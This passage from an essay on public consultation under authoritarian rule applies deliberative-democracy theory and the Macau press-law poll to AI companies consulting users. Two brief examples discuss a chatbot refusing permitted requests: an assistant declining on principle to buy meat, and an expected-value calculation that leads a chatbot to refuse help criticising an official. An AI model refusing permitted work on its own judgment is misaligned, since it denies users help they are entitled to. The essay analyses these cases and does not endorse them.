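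Lafont still sees good uses for panels that do not decide. If a panel agrees with the general public but not with existing policy, that suggests the political system isn't responding to people, and it makes it harder for officials to dismiss the public's view as ignorant. Tanzanians' support for publishing gas contracts, which their government was resisting, could be used in this way. A panel can also warn the public about a subject most people have no opinion on yet. Lafont's example is gene editing, and AI agents would have been a good one in 2024.

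Both uses require the wider public to hear about the result and argue over it. Serbian journalists mostly ignored the citizens' assemblies, and in a closed autocracy the censor can block reports of an awkward finding. Lafont's objection to binding panels applies everywhere, but her alternative therefore works much less well where the press is not free.

### Influence as a matter of degree

He and Warren distinguish the power to decide from the influence people have by giving reasons, so they can give a consultation some credit even if its organiser keeps the final say. How much credit it gets can vary. In the city of Haining, in Zhejiang, people with complaints against the authorities can choose a jury from a pool of a hundred, including forty ordinary citizens as well as deputies, lawyers and mediators. The jurors can vote on whether an official body did its job adequately, and the city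 has to announce the votes on the spot. This gives citizens far more influence than a questionnaire does, though they still cannot remove the officials.

In their introduction, James Fishkin and Jane Mansbridge argue that legitimacy depends on a real link between what the public wants and what the government does, and that this link is reversed when leaders manufacture public opinion. By this test, Zeguo did better in 2005 than Hungary did in 2025, even though Hungary's government faced an election it could lose and Zeguo's did not. Zeguo's officials changed their plans because of what residents said, whereas Orbán's government advertised its own policy and then presented the replies as a mandate.

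Residents had a real choice about Zeguo's sewage works but not in Moscow's Luhansk vote. Treating every consultation without elections as illegitimate would ignore this difference.

The weakness of this position is that the ruler can take the influence back. Jiang Zhaohua, Zeguo's Party secretary, kept his promise, but the people's congress later rejected results three times. Residents had influence as long as officials found it useful or their superiors insisted on it. *Authoritarian deliberation revisited* (He and Wagenaar, 2018) also describes a "soft coercion" that accompanies much of this deliberation, as the Party appeals to public reason to manage conflicts. If people agree partly because they sense what is expected of them, their agreement does not rest on reasons alone.

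Legitimacy also depends on who is left out. He and Warren expect people excluded from a decision to see it as an imposition, however good the discussion was. In Zeguo, registered residents had some influence over how the township spent its money, but migrant workers had none.

These points support the modest claim and allow it to be stronger in some places than others. But even a large amount of influence is not authorisation, because an organiser who has always listened can stop listening.

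### Standards for institutions that nobody elects

International bodies make rules that affect billions of people, though there are no world elections. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for judging these bodies. They define legitimacy as the right to rule, which includes the right to make rules and penalize violations. An AI company makes and enforces rules on a small scale when it suspends a user for breaking its policies.

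They think it is unrealistic to demand that a body such as the World Trade Organization be as democratic as a state, but that the consent of governments is too weak a test. Their own standard has several parts, and the table shows how each applies to an AI company that consults people worldwide.

| Requirement | What it means | How an AI company does |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of democratic states | Democracies continue to accept the institution | Partly met, since democracies let the company operate and can regulate it |
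| Minimal moral acceptability | It does not violate basic human rights | Depends on its conduct, such as whether it helps the police find dissidents |
| Comparative benefit | It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better | Plausible for the chatbot, but less so for the company's sole control over its rules |
| Integrity | Its conduct matches its stated procedures and goals | Testable only if it promised something specific |
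| Openness to scrutiny | Outsiders can get the information they need and can challenge its goals | Mixed, since OpenAI published participants' answers but Meta does not name the authors of its proposals |

Consulting the public can help with the last two rows, but it isn't essential to any of them. A company could satisfy much of the standard by publishing its rules, respecting human rights and letting researchers investigate it, without consulting a random sample of the public. Nor would consulting 10,000 people excuse a company that handed over dissidents' conversations.

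The standard also relies on elections more than it appears to. Buchanan and Keohane count a democracy's consent because its citizens can hold their government to account. A government that does not answer to its people cannot pass on their authority, so Saudi Arabia's permission to operate adds nothing to a company's legitimacy. Voters, reporters and campaigners in other countries are a Saudi user's main protection, and they may have little interest in how a chatbot behaves in Arabic. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that have neither a strong government nor a genuine democratic public, which is closer to the Saudi user's situation.

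Some theorists require more than this. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) raises the argument that decisions about AI are democratically legitimate only if they are open to democratic influence. It also expresses doubt that the public will have this influence while multinational companies and private standard-setting bodies are so prominent. A company can meet most of Buchanan and Keohane's requirements without giving the public this influence. Meta, for example, would do so if it listened carefully to every forum but then made whatever decision it preferred.

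### Representatives chosen by lot

In *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy* (2017), the political theorist Hélène Landemore questions whether elections are what makes a government democratic. She starts from five criteria proposed by the political scientist Robert Dahl: effective participation, an equal vote when the decision is made, informed understanding, control of the agenda, and the inclusion of all adults. She argues that voting every few years satisfies at most two of these, the equal vote and inclusion. Usually only people with money or connections get elected, and everyone else can do little more than criticise.

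Landemore would make random selection the normal way of choosing representatives. Members would rotate out after a limited time, and citizens outside the assembly could propose laws. If she is right, the lack of elections does not by itself prevent a randomly chosen group from representing the public.

Zeguo's ping-pong ball draw only superficially resembles Landemore's proposal. She requires everyone to have an equal chance of serving, which the migrants in Zeguo did not have. She also wants members to rotate, whereas Zeguo later invited the same people back each year. Her assemblies depend on liberal rights, a right to put new questions on the agenda, and protection for whistleblowers. Without these, even a fair lottery would leave the people it selects unprotected from the officials who convened them.

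Scale is also a problem for a global company, and it makes Landemore's case much stronger for a town than for the users of a chatbot. If Zeguo drew 275 new people every year from its 120,000 registered residents, someone who lived there for sixty years would have about a 13% chance of serving at least once. If a company with 500 million users drew 1,000 a year, the chance over the same period would be about one in 8,000. Almost no user would ever serve, so the rest would have to accept the panel's decisions because it resembled them, and Lafont disputes that resemblance is a reason to accept them.

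Giving panels more power is also different from doing without elections. Fishkin and Mansbridge note that none of their contributors argued for replacing competitive elections with such panels.

### China's "whole-process people's democracy"

The Chinese government makes a similar complaint about elections in defending its own system, which its 2021 white paper *China: Democracy That Works* calls "whole-process people's democracy". The white paper argues that people should take part continuously, through consultation, decision-making, management and oversight as well as elections, and that a system is not truly democratic if they are ignored after polling day. It adds that a country's own people should judge whether it is a democracy.

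The Party set out the role of consultation in its directives of 2013 and 2015. In He and Warren's summary, consultation is supposed to draw on the people's wisdom, bring expertise into policy, keep society harmonious by giving demands an official channel, and strengthen the legitimacy of the Party's leadership. The long-term goal is a complete system of consultation across many institutions, and the ultimate goal is that "the people are the masters".

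The government has a point about elections, and Landemore's criticism of them is much the same. Zeguo is also a real example of people influencing a decision between elections. But Dahl's criteria count against China's system more heavily than against the systems it criticises:

- Residents rarely control the agenda. He and Warren report that political elites decide which subjects are open to discussion and where.
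- Censorship limits informed understanding, as the experiment with students in Beijing showed.
- Nobody outside the Party's own institutions has a vote on who leads the country.

One of the Party's stated aims for consultation is to strengthen its own leadership. This also conflicts with the claim that the people are the masters, because people can't use a consultation with that aim to choose different leaders.

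It is fair to let the Chinese people judge their political system, but they would need to be able to reject it. The Party's ban on discussing liberal democracy also keeps them from openly comparing the two systems. Their high trust in the national government is good evidence of sociological legitimacy, even though surveys exaggerate that trust. But trust cannot establish a right to rule, and neither can the greater confidence Vietnamese firms had in their government after a consultation.

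### Whether a chatbot's principles coerce anyone

A company may not need authorisation if its model's principles do not restrict anyone's freedom. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines when they do, considering both authority and coercion. Authority changes people's reasons for acting, as when a teacher tells pupils to do something, while coercion restricts what people are free to do. Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is the more pressing worry because chatbots seldom give orders but often refuse requests. Any coercion comes from the people who set the model's rules and act through it.

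In one example, an AI assistant refuses to buy meat on principle. This is no more coercive than a supermarket that sells only vegan food, provided the user can easily shop elsewhere. It becomes coercive if the assistant is the standard way to shop, or the only legal one.

By this reasoning, an American whom one chatbot refuses to help is not being coerced, because several others are available. A user in China has much less choice, because every chatbot offered to the public there must uphold core socialist values. Switching to another one does not help with a question about the Party. Authorisation matters most in places like this, where the state has removed the alternatives and companies carry out its rules, but these are also the places where people are least able to give it.

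Even in open markets, the freedom to leave has limits. A person who never uses a chatbot can still receive propaganda written with one. People also have less choice if companies adopt the same rules, which a shared consultation such as Meta's industry-wide forum could encourage.

Even where a model's principles coerce people, a public process may not justify them. Steingrüber and Baum point out that any such process needs rules, which somebody has to justify too. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, the organisers chose a formula that gave small groups a near-veto. Participants could have voted on the formula, but that vote would also have needed a counting rule. The only principles everyone agrees on may also be too vague to guide a model, such as "The AI should be fun".

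Experts can instead handle moral disagreement by weighting each moral view according to its probability of being right. Suppose a company gives 70% to the view that helping a user criticise an official is mildly good (+1) and 30% to the view that it is seriously wrong (−5). The expected value is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the chatbot should refuse. If the company lowers the second view to 10% and raises the first to 90%, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so the chatbot should help. The method is consistent, but the answer depends on numbers the company picks, and a company afraid of losing a market has a motive to pick cautious ones.

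Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public input and preventing any one AI system, or any one set of values, from becoming unavoidable. For people under authoritarian rule, access to several differently trained models could be more valuable than taking part in a consultation, although a government that fears such access can block the models.

### A public constitution for every model in a country

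Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that when a company such as Anthropic writes its model's principles alone, it asks the public to trust it with political choices. He calls this a political community deficit, because the principles do not come from the shared values and debates of any self-governing people. He proposes that citizens draft an AI constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. All the most advanced models operating in the country would have to use it in training, whoever makes them.

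This comes closer to authorisation than anything Meta, OpenAI or CIP has done, because the result would bind the companies. But if every model in a country follows one constitution, someone who rejects it cannot switch to a model that follows a different one, and by Steingrüber and Baum's reasoning the constitution then needs a stronger justification. In a democracy it might have one, because citizens could campaign against a clause and elect a government that would change it.

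An authoritarian government could make a public constitution for AI binding while controlling how it is written and debated. China already requires every public chatbot to follow a set of values, and it invited comments on the rule. But it lacks the free debate in which Abiri wants people to contest the principles. Without that debate, a public constitution would present the state's values as the public's.

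### When a government and its citizens want different things

Suppose 70% of a fair Saudi sample wants a chatbot to explain criticisms of the government, but the government does not want it to. If no law forbids such explanations, the company can reasonably follow its users. A government's values are not binding just because it has stated them, and this government has no electoral mandate to speak for its people. The modest claim about the consultation's legitimacy is enough here, because nobody has to ask the chatbot for these criticisms.

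If the law forbids those answers, the company has a harder choice between obeying, leaving the country and breaking the law. Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning weakens the government's claim to obedience, but it does not give the company that authority. The Saudis in Meta's 2024 forum discussed how AI agents should behave, and nobody asked them whether a foreign company should overrule their state. A company that defies the law needs a reason that does not depend on the poll, such as a refusal to help persecute people.

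The poll would still be useful because users, unlike the company's staff abroad, could go to prison for what they ask. Before answering such questions, the company should find out whether people understand the risk and want to take it.

Majority support is not enough to justify a use of AI. If 70% of citizens wanted AI to monitor a religious minority, the company should refuse, whether or not the government agreed. It should also be careful about treating the values people express as their own, because frightened people may repeat the government's position. A company that followed their answers would then be following the government without realising it.

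A company can often avoid deciding for a whole country by letting each user choose, for example, whether a chatbot discusses politics or remembers the conversation. That doesn't work for systems that governments use on people, such as facial recognition. The person in front of the camera has no settings to change and may not be able to vote against the government that installed it.

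## How consultations are captured, and which safeguards help

In December 2011 the government of Macau, a former Portuguese colony that returned to Chinese rule in 1999, paid for a deliberative poll on the city's press and broadcasting laws and published the results on its website. In August 2014 a committee of 400 people chose the chief executive, who heads the city's government. That month activists organised a vote on whether residents should elect the chief executive themselves, and police detained organisers of the vote.

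### A government's poll on its press law

Macau's Press Law dates from 1990, when Portugal still ruled the city. It required a press council within a year and an official code for journalists within 180 days, but neither was ever created. Most journalists and media companies rejected any government role in them, according to Macao News' *Govt vows to reveal press bill in mid-April*. The government began revising the law in 2010 and invited bids for an opinion survey in 2011. It chose a local firm that proposed a deliberative poll led by James Fishkin.

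The government's Information Bureau describes the poll in its consultation paper, *《出版法》修訂諮詢文本* (2013). Interviewers first questioned 2,036 residents and 67 journalists by telephone. The organisers then invited a random selection from each group, and 277 residents and 29 journalists attended the event on 4 December. The journalists deliberated separately because a random sample of the population would have included hardly any of them.

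According to the organisers' leaflet (2011), participants answered a questionnaire by telephone, again on arrival and again at the end of the day. Comparing the three sets of answers can separate changes made before the event, for example because people read the briefing, from changes made during it. An advisory committee whose members held differing views checked the briefing. More than 60 observers came, and they could enter the discussion rooms.

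Most residents thought the Press Law needed attention. They leaned towards a press council set up without legislation, led by journalists and including members of the public. Most also thought a code for journalists was important, but they disagreed about whether the law or journalists' own associations should establish it. In the small groups, both residents and journalists feared that official involvement would interfere with free speech. The bureau's summary gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how much the discussion changed people's minds.

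In September 2013 the bureau published a draft that deleted the clauses on the council and the code. It put the broadcasting law on hold, saying new telecommunications rules had to come first. It then held a 33-day comment period. Only nine members of the public attended its meetings, along with 49 people from the media.

In *《出版法》修訂諮詢總結報告* (2014), the bureau answered the comments under eleven headings and changed the draft under five. The most important change removed a rule that raised the maximum sentence by a third for crimes committed through publications. The bureau also restored two protections it had planned to delete, including one that lets courts fine first offenders instead of imprisoning them. It refused to let journalists see state secrets, but tied the meaning of "state secrets" to the definition in Macau's national security law.

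The poll's documented influence ends with this draft, which still needed the legislature's approval. Even in the draft, the government gave up little, because it had never managed to apply the clauses it deleted. Residents had also wanted a council with public members, but the bureau's principle was to delete clauses and add none, so journalists were left to decide whether to create one.

### An unofficial vote on universal suffrage

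Three activist groups organised the 2014 vote. They asked residents whether the chief executive should be elected by universal suffrage in 2019, and whether they had confidence in Chui Sai On, the only candidate that year. In the newspaper column *Kapok*, Sautedé (2014), a scholar who had surveyed Macau residents on the subject, argued that the vote was not illegal, though its result would have no legal force.

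The groups asked to set up polling stations in the street, but the city's civic affairs bureau refused because it did not consider an opinion poll an assembly. In their appeal, described in Macau Daily Times' *Civil referendum* (2014), the organisers argued that a sample survey represents citizens passively, whereas voters express their own views, much as demonstrators do. Jason Chao, one of the organisers, pointed out that the bureau had allowed another group he led to hold street polls on political development in 2012.

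The organisers of the unofficial vote lost in Macau's Court of Final Appeal. According to Macau Daily Times' *TUI rules against placement of referendum polls in the streets* (2014), the judges accepted that citizens may do anything the law does not forbid. But they held that the authorities only have to make room for activities that the law recognises as rights, such as assemblies, and that an unofficial vote was not one of them.

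On 24 August volunteers took tablet computers to five places in the city to help people vote. Police detained five activists, according to the South China Morning Post's *Macau unofficial democracy poll halted as police detain five activists*, though a later local report put the number at 24. Varsity (2014), a student magazine in Hong Kong, reports that police also arrested two journalists covering the vote.

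The legal basis for stopping the vote was a privacy law. Voters had to give their identity card numbers so that the organisers could prevent double voting. The data protection office declared that collecting personal information for such a vote was inherently illegitimate, and that voters' consent was therefore invalid.

Voting continued online. Macau Daily Times' *Over 8,600 vote in unofficial referendum* (2014) reports that 8,688 people voted, 95% of them in favour of universal suffrage. On the second question, 7,762 people (89.3%) said they had no confidence in Chui, who won the official selection the same day with 380 votes.

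The 95% is a poor estimate of public opinion, because the voters selected themselves and supporters of the government had little reason to take part. In Sautedé's 2009 survey, 51% chose universal suffrage from four options. The gap between the two results is very large, but it doesn't measure the bias exactly, because the survey was five years old and offered more choices.

Chao came under investigation for aggravated disobedience. He had to report regularly to the authorities and notify them before leaving Macau for more than five days, according to Macau Daily Times' *Referendum detentions “hard to justify,” UM scholar says*. He complained to prosecutors that officials had abused their powers. Macau Daily Times' *Referendum organizers to issue report slamming gov’t* (2015) reports that a year later he was still waiting for an outcome, and that the privacy office was asking about the transfer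 of voters' data abroad, which could bring a fine of up to 80,000 patacas (about 10,000 dollars).

The government could give its own poll a hall, a budget and foreign experts, while the activists could not even get a place on the pavement for theirs. The polls differed in their questions as well as their conveners. The activists asked who should rule, which was far more threatening than asking who should sit on a press council. The permission Chao received in 2012 suggests that officials objected less to the general subject than to a rival verdict on their candidate in the week he was selected.

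### The cases compared

The table applies the five questions to the main consultations. The fourth column is the least certain, because nobody can directly observe whether people hold back.

| Consultation | Who set the agenda? | Who took part? | Could they speak freely? | What happened to the result? | Who could challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeguo, 2005 | Township officials | Random sample, without migrants | Probably, on building projects | Township built the top twelve projects | Mainly other parts of the state |
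| Macau press law, 2011 | Government | Random sample, plus journalists | Apparently | Clauses removed from a draft law | Readers of the published report |
| Macau suffrage vote, 2014 | Activists | Volunteers | At some risk | No change | The government, openly |
| Uganda, 2014 | Researchers and officials | Random sample with too many men | Less certain on local authorities | No documented change | Other researchers |
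| Vietnam, 2014–15 | Ministry | Randomly invited firms | Probably, on chemical safety | Three changes to a regulation | Firms, through their chamber |
| Tanzania, 2015 | Researchers | National random sample | Apparently | No documented change | Researchers and opposition politicians |
| Serbia, 2020 | Researchers, with activists' topics | Quotas and activists | Apparently, in Belgrade | No change | Press and opposition, but few took notice |
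| Moscow's Active Citizen | City | Volunteers | Uncertain, since the city holds the accounts | Minor decisions carried out | Activists, using partial data |
| China's chatbot rules, 2023 | Regulator | Volunteers, notably companies and experts | Doubtful on political values | Technical duties relaxed | Nobody outside could see the comments |
| Hungary's Voks 2025 | Government | Volunteers | Yes, but most opponents stayed away | Support for existing policy | Rival party, pollsters and voters |
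| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Organisers and participants | Recruited Americans | Yes | One model trained on the result | Anyone, from published votes |
| Meta's AI agents forum, 2024 | Company | Recruited samples in five countries | Probably, on product features | No product named | Selected researchers |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | Company | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Probably | Some clauses reworded | Researchers, from published answers |
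| Global Dialogues, Round 9 | CIP | Paid online volunteers | Varies by country | No decision named | Limited by missing country figures |

Organisers most often had the chance to capture a consultation when they set the agenda. In eight of the fourteen cases, the body that would act on the result chose the subject by itself. Six of those eight consultations changed something, compared with one of the other six. The cases are not a random sample, and some of the changes were tiny. But the pattern makes sense, because organisers tend to ask questions whose answers they can accept.

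Uptake is the next weak point, since even an honest result may have no effect or, as in Hungary, only lend legitimacy to a decision already made. Sampling is nearly as vulnerable. Self-selection skewed Voks 2025 and the Macau vote in opposite political directions, and Zeguo's officials later reserved a third of the seats for local notables.

Question wording did the most visible damage, in Hungary's earlier questionnaires and Moscow's vote on Luhansk. There is less evidence of biased briefing, though Meta helped write the briefing material for its own forum and Hungary's government advertised its preferred answer. No one has proven a false count in any of the fourteen consultations. That is partly because outsiders could not check several of them, but organisers who control the question also seldom need to falsify the count.

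### Safeguards on the question and the sample

**A convener from outside the country** can raise subjects the government would rather avoid. Researchers in Tanzania asked about gas contracts that the government was keeping secret. Academics from Stanford, Lisbon and Hong Kong ran the Macau poll and probably made the briefing and discussions fairer, but their client had chosen the subject. To be independent, a foreign convener must be able to add a question the client dislikes and publish the answer.

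**Letting participants set the agenda** closes the same gap and also limits loaded wording. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public wrote most of the statements they voted on, though the organisers then removed about three quarters of them. Macau's small groups could write questions for the experts but could not change the questionnaire. No experiment in these cases compares an open agenda with a closed one, so the argument for this safeguard rests mostly on what closed agendas left out. An easy minimum is to offer "none of these" as an answer and publish how many people choose it.

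**Random recruitment** has the strongest evidence. It keeps organised blocs from filling the sample and would have prevented the error in Voks 2025. It also reaches people who would never volunteer. The Macau government heard from 277 residents in its random sample but only nine at its open meetings. Random recruitment does not control what participants are asked.

**Anonymous responses** make it harder for an organiser to steer answers through fear. The list experiments in China and Russia suggest that some people hide sensitive views, but their estimates of how many differ. Anonymity also makes double voting harder to prevent, as the activists in Macau found. Separating the eligibility check from the vote eases this conflict.

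### Safeguards on the result

**Published raw data** let outsiders repeat the count and look for findings the organiser ignored. The Macau poll's final report runs to more than 1,800 pages, with the questionnaires and full transcripts. But a government can publish every comment it receives and still conceal how many people disagreed. The report on the city's later consultation about a new municipal body gave no clear figure for opposing views, Macau Business (2018) noted, and the official in charge said his staff had not yet classified all the opinions.

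**A commitment in advance to respond** addresses the risk that the organiser will ignore the findings. The organiser promises to answer each main finding by a certain date and to give reasons for any refusal, which is weaker than promising to obey. Macau's 2014 report shows that a government without electoral accountability can respond in some detail, and journalists there won real changes to the draft. Zeguo's leaders went further and kept a promise to obey, but a similar promise in Hungary meant little because the government could predict the answer.

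**Independent audit** protects the count, and with proper access it can also cover recruitment and briefing. An auditor can check a random sample instead of every record. If 1% of the records in a large vote are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor still has to recognise it as false, which may require contacting the supposed voter. The evidence for audits here comes mostly from cases that lacked a proper one. Outsiders could not properly check Hungary's counts or Moscow's vote on a metro station's name, so doubts about both persisted.

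**A parallel poll by a rival** can expose bias in the wording, the sample and the count. The best example is Hungary, where representative polls showed how far Voks 2025 exaggerated opposition to Ukraine's EU membership. The rival should use a random sample, since the Hungarian opposition's own questionnaire was also badly skewed. This safeguard depends on the state tolerating it. In Macau, police stopped activists' street voting when they attempted something similar, and Sautedé doubted that any university there would have dared to run the vote for them.

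**A right of appeal** helps with uptake only if the body hearing the appeal can overrule the organiser. The activists in Macau could go to court, and the court gave reasons for its decision, but it found that they had no enforceable right. A company could do better by letting an outside panel decide whether it had reported the results fairly and answered them as promised. None of the AI consultations in the table gave participants such an appeal.

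Random recruitment, published data and a rival poll are the safeguards with the clearest evidence, but all three mainly protect the accuracy of the results. Capture is more common in setting the agenda and in deciding whether and how to use the results. Protecting those stages requires the organiser to give up some power voluntarily, or someone else to be able to take it away.

### What participants and organisers risk

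Several of these safeguards need personal data, which can endanger the people who provide it. An organiser may hold names, identity numbers, payment records, device addresses and recordings. Written comments can also identify someone, such as a nurse who describes the only clinic in her district. The survey firm may hold a second copy of these records. Local police and courts can demand them, as can authorities in the country where the server is hosted.

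In Macau, the privacy regulator demanded voters' identity numbers. Chao refused to hand them over, and acknowledged that this meant disobeying the authorities. Keeping the data abroad did not solve the problem, because the authorities treated the transfer as a possible offence.

A record that seems harmless can become dangerous when the politics change. The discussions in 2011 were open to observers and a film crew, and the organisers published transcripts. Only 29 journalists were in the room, so colleagues might recognise a speaker even without a name. Macau's press has since become much less free. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Macao media outlet announces closure amid growing legal pressure and risks* (2025) reports that police held two reporters from the critical magazine *All About Macau* for 11 hours, and that the authorities later cancelled its registration. According to *Macau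 revokes six publications, registers six new titles* (Shaw, 2026), the government's stated reason was that the magazine had stopped publishing for too long. State Media Monitor notes that three of the magazine's former reporters face criminal charges. Nothing connects these events to the poll, but organisers should assume that a harsher government may later read their files.

Consultations can also put people other than respondents at risk. Truex knew of nobody in China who had got into trouble over a survey answer, and in Macau the reported detentions were of activists and journalists. Local staff are easier to find than an anonymous voter, and they stay in the country when foreign researchers leave. During a similar vote in 2019, people who wanted the voting website taken down threatened the organisers and tried to surround their offices, Macau Daily Times reported.

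The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind American rules on research with human subjects, requires informed consent, a justifiable balance of risks and benefits, and fair selection of subjects. In a consultation under authoritarian rule, consent is not informed unless people know who could demand to see their answers. The risk to them is hard to justify if the organiser has already decided, because their answers can then do no good. It is unfair to recruit mainly people who need the payment too much to refuse.

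An organiser should not ask a question if participants could be punished for answering honestly and the organiser cannot keep their answers from those who would punish them. Removing names may not be enough. If all twenty participants from one village criticise the police, publishing the village's result exposes them all. The organiser could combine that village's result with those of other villages, or leave the question out.

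Researchers have made such choices before. Malesky and Taussig did not ask Vietnamese managers about the Communist Party's authority, though their concern was unreliable answers. Chen and Yang promised Beijing students that they would erase the data if officials asked for it. An organiser can make that promise only if it controls every copy of the data and the law does not forbid deletion.

### Lending credit to a captured process

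Critics can object that safeguards make a captured consultation worse by making it look respectable. Suppose Moscow had put its question about Luhansk to a perfect random sample, with anonymous answers and an audited count. Participants still could not have rejected the name, but the result would have been harder to dismiss than a vote by volunteers. The Vietnamese experiment adds to this worry, because asking firms for comments raised their confidence in officials even though few of the firms influenced the regulation.

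The Macau poll is a milder example. The government said it had no fixed position, then found that the views of journalists and residents were compatible with the principle it had upheld. This finding may well be right, and anyone can check it against the published report. But Fishkin's reputation and the foreign observers also helped make the process look open, on a subject where the government had little to lose.

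The objection is right about safeguards that protect only the technique, but less persuasive against those that could embarrass the organiser. An outside convener can refuse to start without a written right to publish everything, insist that participants be allowed to reject all the options, and publish a list of the questions the organiser would not allow. If a government rejects these terms, the convener should decline the work, because a better sample would then mostly help the government claim a mandate.

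### Leaving people out

If outsiders too often decline to consult people under authoritarian rule, those people may have no say in AI. A company that consulted only people in democracies would leave out most of the world's population. Its models would still reach many of the people it left out, with rules chosen by its staff, foreign users or their own governments. Companies can also use caution as an excuse, since consulting Americans is cheaper and carries less risk of trouble with authoritarian governments.

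This is a good argument for asking more questions, but not for asking every question. Saudis can safely say whether an AI agent should remember their conversations, and a company has no ethical reason to leave them out of that decision. They cannot safely answer questions about criticising the king. On those, the company can learn from emigrants, exiled journalists and human rights groups, as long as it does not present their views as those of the Saudi public. It can also test whether its model gives worse answers about politics in Arabic than in English, which puts no one in Saudi Arabia at risk.

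Some protections should not wait for a consultation. A company does not need a poll to decide to resist handing a dissident's conversations to the police. If it cannot safely ask people how its chatbot should discuss their rulers, it still has to choose, and it should publish that choice as its own.
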